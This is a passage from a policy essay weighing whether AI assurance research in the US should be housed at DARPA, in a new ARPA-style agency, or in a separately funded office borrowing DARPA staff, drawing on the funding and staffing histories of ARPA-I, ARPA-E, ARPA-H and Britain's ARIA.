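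The Senate Appropriations Committee, which Collins then chaired, went further in its bill for fiscal year 2026. It proposed $9 million for ARPA-I, and the text on Bill Sponsor reserves at least $6 million of that for a northeastern university with similar experience. That would have left a programme manager at most $3 million to allocate freely. The same $6 million would be less than 2% of ARPA-E's budget, so a large agency can fund a legislator's local project and still pursue its purpose.

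The White House's *Department of Transportation* (2026) shows that ARPA-I committed $17 million in fiscal year 2025 and expected to commit $5 million in 2026. It shows nothing for 2027. The administration's budget request the year before, published by GovInfo, included $10 million for ARPA-I, but its 2027 request for the same research office sets aside no money for the agency. The rule that ARPA-I's money must be separate does not guarantee that the agency receives any.

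Since its first grant, ARPA-I has begun a second project, which uses aircraft with laser scanners to map roads and the slopes above them. It also launched a prize contest in August 2025, which drew nearly 450 entries, and scheduled the final for September 2026, with prizes of up to $1 million. It relied on staff from the Volpe Center, a transportation research centre in the same department, for much of this work. They helped with operational planning and running the contest, according to the Volpe Center's *Partnering with ARPA-I* (2026). The agency has hired a director, Vincent Tang, who used to work at DARPA. The Department of Transportation's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* page still calls it "a newly designated agency".

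Not every delay can fairly be blamed on a lack of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Applying ARPA-I* (2023) points out that federal research on transportation has always been small, and that states, cities, counties and private companies own different parts of the infrastructure. A new method therefore has to win over many separate buyers. The presidency also changed hands in January 2025. Still, ARPA-E moved much faster. Congress gave it $400 million, and it announced its first awards eight months later.

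A law that created an AI assurance agency but left its funding until later would risk producing another ARPA-I. The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act would authorise $10 million over five years. If the agency received only that, it could pay for about four projects of ARPA-E's average size and would have nothing left for staff.

### How much faster would DARPA be?

The best argument for DARPA is that it already has the legal powers, offices and contracting staff that a new agency would have to acquire.

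DARPA's speed in AI assurance is less impressive. AI Forge took about ten months to launch after the White House asked for it, and three months later it still had no active projects. DARPA moved faster with AIQ, the programme on mathematical guarantees, which it expected to start seven months after the call for proposals. AI Forge works through a forum of universities and companies, and it may have been slow because DARPA had to organise that forum first.

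Once funded, new agencies have started research in roughly the time DARPA needed for AI Forge. ARPA-E made its first awards eight months after the stimulus law. ARPA-H announced its first research programme, on osteoarthritis, in May 2023, about 14 months after Congress funded it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled on DARPA, formally began work in January 2023 and launched a £59 million programme on AI safeguards in 2024.

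Among the agencies modelled on DARPA, ARPA-I has spent years setting itself up, but the well-funded ones did not. Most of the risk comes earlier, while Congress decides whether to create and fund a new agency. ARPA-E got its first real budget about 18 months after it was authorised. ARPA-H got its money within about a year of the president's proposal, but it had the president's personal support and a popular subject, and Congress had just lived through a pandemic. If Congress took up a proposal for an assurance agency early in 2027 and moved as fast as it did for ARPA-H, the money would arrive in early 2028. The first research might then begin near the end of that year, whereas DARPA could start another programme in 2027.

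DARPA's experienced managers are a smaller advantage than they seem, because they serve short terms and few have run many programmes. A manager who chooses radar projects well may also not be able to tell a promising interpretability method from a poor one. The more lasting experience belongs to the office directors who question managers' plans and the contracting staff who know how to end an agreement early. The Federation of American Scientists expected ARPA-I to need the culture and methods that earlier agencies had developed since the 1950s. A new agency can recruit people who know them, as ARPA-H did when it hired Renee Wegrzyn, a former DARPA manager, as its first director. It is less clear whether a few recruits can reproduce a whole agency's habits.

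### Military purpose and civilian users

The Congressional Research Service describes DARPA's purpose as preserving the military's technological superiority. This is a serious objection to building on DARPA for anyone who wants assurance research to serve hospitals, schools and benefits offices. The usual reply is that DARPA's research has often spread to civilian life, as the internet did. That reply is sound for general methods, such as ways of finding backdoors.

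The case for building on DARPA is weaker for tests, because tests reflect the needs of whoever pays for them and nearly all of AI Forge's government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. Of the objections to DARPA, this is the one best supported by its record so far.

A civilian agency might not serve civilian users reliably either. In 2025 ARPA-H ended three programmes, including one on hospital cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. That programme's subject is close to the work an assurance agency would do for hospitals. A civilian mandate allows a director to fund such research but does not guarantee that the agency will start or continue it.

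DARPA could also keep results secret, since some of its work is classified and publishing a method for detecting sabotage in a military model might help a saboteur avoid detection. But there is little evidence that secrecy has held back its assurance research, so the argument that it would publish less is conjecture for now. AI Forge asks teams to release their results under open-source licences, and the clearest case of officials blocking publication involves a civilian centre, CAISI, whose assessments the administration stopped in June 2026. Whichever agency it funded, Congress could require teams to publish unclassified results and ask for a written reason whenever the agency withheld them.

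The claim that DARPA is distant from the leading AI companies is also mostly conjecture. Some of the companies' employees have objected to military work, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. But companies are evidently willing to deal with the military when they have a reason to. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and eight companies attended AI Forge's workshop.

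A new agency would have no more right than DARPA to study the inside of closed models. It could open an office near the companies that build them, as the Institute for Progress suggests in its own proposal. ARPA-H, for example, has offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Dallas as well as Washington. But DARPA could open a branch near the companies too, so location is a poor reason to create a new agency.

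One advantage of DARPA is that the armed forces may want to buy the results of its successful projects. ARPA-E has no such customer inside its own department, so its projects had to attract private investors. A civilian AI assurance agency would be in a similar position to ARPA-E. Companies would probably buy a tool that stopped prompt injection, because they lose money from such attacks, but it is less clear who would buy a better explanation of how a model reasons. The agency would need to find users for that sort of result early, perhaps among the federal departments that buy AI.

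### Would a separate budget be safer?

Supporters of a new agency hope that a statute and a separate budget would protect the research from competing priorities. Inside DARPA, assurance competes with hypersonic weapons and the agency's other work. A new director could also decide that AI Forge has done enough, and nothing in its present arrangements would prevent that.

ARPA-E shows that a separate agency can survive a president's opposition but still lose much of its budget. President Trump has repeatedly tried to abolish it or cut it deeply. *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding* (Almeida, 2026), a post by the funding tracker Granted AI, reports that the administration asked for $200 million for fiscal year 2026 and Congress provided about $350 million. That was almost a quarter less than the $460 million the agency had received the year before. It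 survived because enough members of Congress wanted to keep it, and by then it had funded hundreds of teams around the country who could explain its value to them.

ARPA-H has also depended on Congress. Its 2026 budget of $1.5 billion was larger than its first, although it laid off at least 15 people in the week that Congress approved the money. The administration had dismissed Wegrzyn the year before, and it has requested $945 million for the agency for 2027, a cut of 37%. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) presents the agency as part of the president's campaign to "Make America Healthy Again", a slogan that did not exist when the agency began. This may be sensible, but it shows how closely a young agency must pay attention to the White House's priorities.

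In the same budget, the president asked to increase DARPA's funding by about 17%. This is only one year's request, and the administration favours military spending in general. Still, a president who disliked an assurance agency could propose closing it, whereas no recent president has wanted to close DARPA. The comparison supports the fear that a new agency would depend on political favour. It is weaker evidence about whether DARPA would spend its larger budget on assurance, which matters more here.

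AI assurance may be easier to defend than clean energy because it has supporters in both parties. But an agency that published unfavorable findings about American AI models could quickly make enemies, as CAISI has. Nobody knows whether support from both parties would survive such a dispute.

Britain tried to protect its new research agency, ARIA, from changes of government. The government planned to spend £800 million on it by 2024–25, and the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Making a new ARPA-style agency work in the UK* (2021) recommended letting it invest over periods longer than a parliament. The law that followed prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA for its first ten years. Congress can't protect an American agency as firmly, because a later Congress can always change the law or refuse to fund the agency.

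Congress can give an assurance programme limited protection by providing several years' money at once. ARPA-H's first $1 billion remained available for about two and a half years, so the agency didn't have to rush to spend it before the end of a budget year. An assurance programme could receive $250 million to use over five years. A later Congress could take back uncommitted money only by passing a law. This protection would work just as well for a programme line inside DARPA.

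### Staff and duplicated work

AI assurance has few experts, and a new agency would compete for them with DARPA, CAISI and AI companies. It might also recruit staff from DARPA, as ARPA-H and ARPA-I did, and so weaken AI Forge, which it would be meant to replace.

A programme of $250 million a year would need only about six managers. About 25 managers leave DARPA every year anyway, so a new agency could try to recruit some of its staff from among them. Few would be specialists in AI, but the agency could pair an experienced manager with a younger researcher who knew the field. A programme of $2 billion a year would need many more managers, but DARPA would find them no easier to hire than a new agency would.

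The shortage of staff therefore limits the size of the programme more than it determines who should run it. A new agency would also have to hire its own lawyers, accountants and contracting officers, a cost that building on DARPA would avoid. For an agency with a few dozen staff, this might take up a noticeable part of the budget.

When Congress was considering ARPA-H, the Congressional Research Service asked whether the agency would duplicate existing programmes or crowd out private investment, according to Citeline's *Biden's 'Advanced Research' Agency May Have Pros And Cons*. Any public programme, including one at DARPA, could crowd out private investment. Duplication is a better objection to a new assurance agency, because AI Forge, AIQ and IARPA's work on hidden triggers already cover much of its likely subject.

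Some duplication would be useful, since nobody knows which methods will work and two agencies may back different ideas. But it would be wasteful for both to pay for the same secure computers or negotiate separately with the same companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* also mentions consolidating existing programmes into a new body, much as the government did with IARPA. An assurance agency that took over AI Forge and AIQ would start with teams and projects already in place. However, DARPA would give up programmes that its military sponsors asked for, and those sponsors might start new ones.

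### Separate money with DARPA's staff

Congress could also combine the two approaches by funding a civilian assurance office separately and letting it use DARPA's managers and contracts. The Institute for Progress's joint office has some of these features, but it would begin with a memorandum and whatever money two departments agreed to contribute. In the combined approach, Congress would provide money specifically for the office and authorise transfers in the same law.

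Suppose Congress gave the office $250 million over five years. NSF and CAISI officials, with advice from users such as hospitals, would choose half of the problems, and the Pentagon would choose the rest. DARPA would lend two or three managers and pay their teams through its own contracting staff. At $50 million a year, the office would cost slightly more than an average DARPA manager oversees, so the loan would not hurt the agency much. If the first projects went well, Congress could increase the budget without first creating a new organisation.

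ARPA-H is the nearest precedent, because it was housed within the National Institutes of Health but its director did not answer to the institutes' leadership. An assurance office could have a similar relationship with DARPA. HSARPA is the example to avoid, because its director answered to the head of the directorate that held the money. The assurance office's director should therefore control the account and have the final say on ending a project, even when a DARPA manager supervises it.

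Borrowed contracts would have limits, because the law restricts the Pentagon's other transaction agreements for prototypes to work with a military purpose. DARPA probably couldn't use one to build a testing system meant only for hospitals, so the NSF or NIST would have to sign that agreement under its own authority. Borrowed managers could be a bigger problem. They would return to DARPA after a few years and might want to build their careers there, so they would have good reason to favour projects that DARPA's leaders liked.

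None of the five copies worked quite this way, so the case for the office rests partly on conjecture. But the office would avoid the best-documented failure, which is creating an agency and then not funding it. It would also let research begin while Congress learned whether civilian work suffered under DARPA's management. If the civilian projects kept losing money or staff to the military ones, Congress would have a concrete reason to make the office independent.

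An independent agency would make sense only if its budget could support its own managers, lawyers and contracting staff. ARPA-E has operated on roughly $200 million to $460 million a year, and the lower figure is a reasonable minimum, though an agency with a narrower field might need less. Congress should fund the first year in the law that creates the agency or in a spending law passed at the same time.

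The law could set a date for the decision. ARPA-E's programmes last about three years, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), so reviewers would have few finished projects to judge before the fourth year. They should ask civilian users whether they had adopted anything the office paid for, because a count of papers or new companies would not address the main objection to leaving the work with DARPA.
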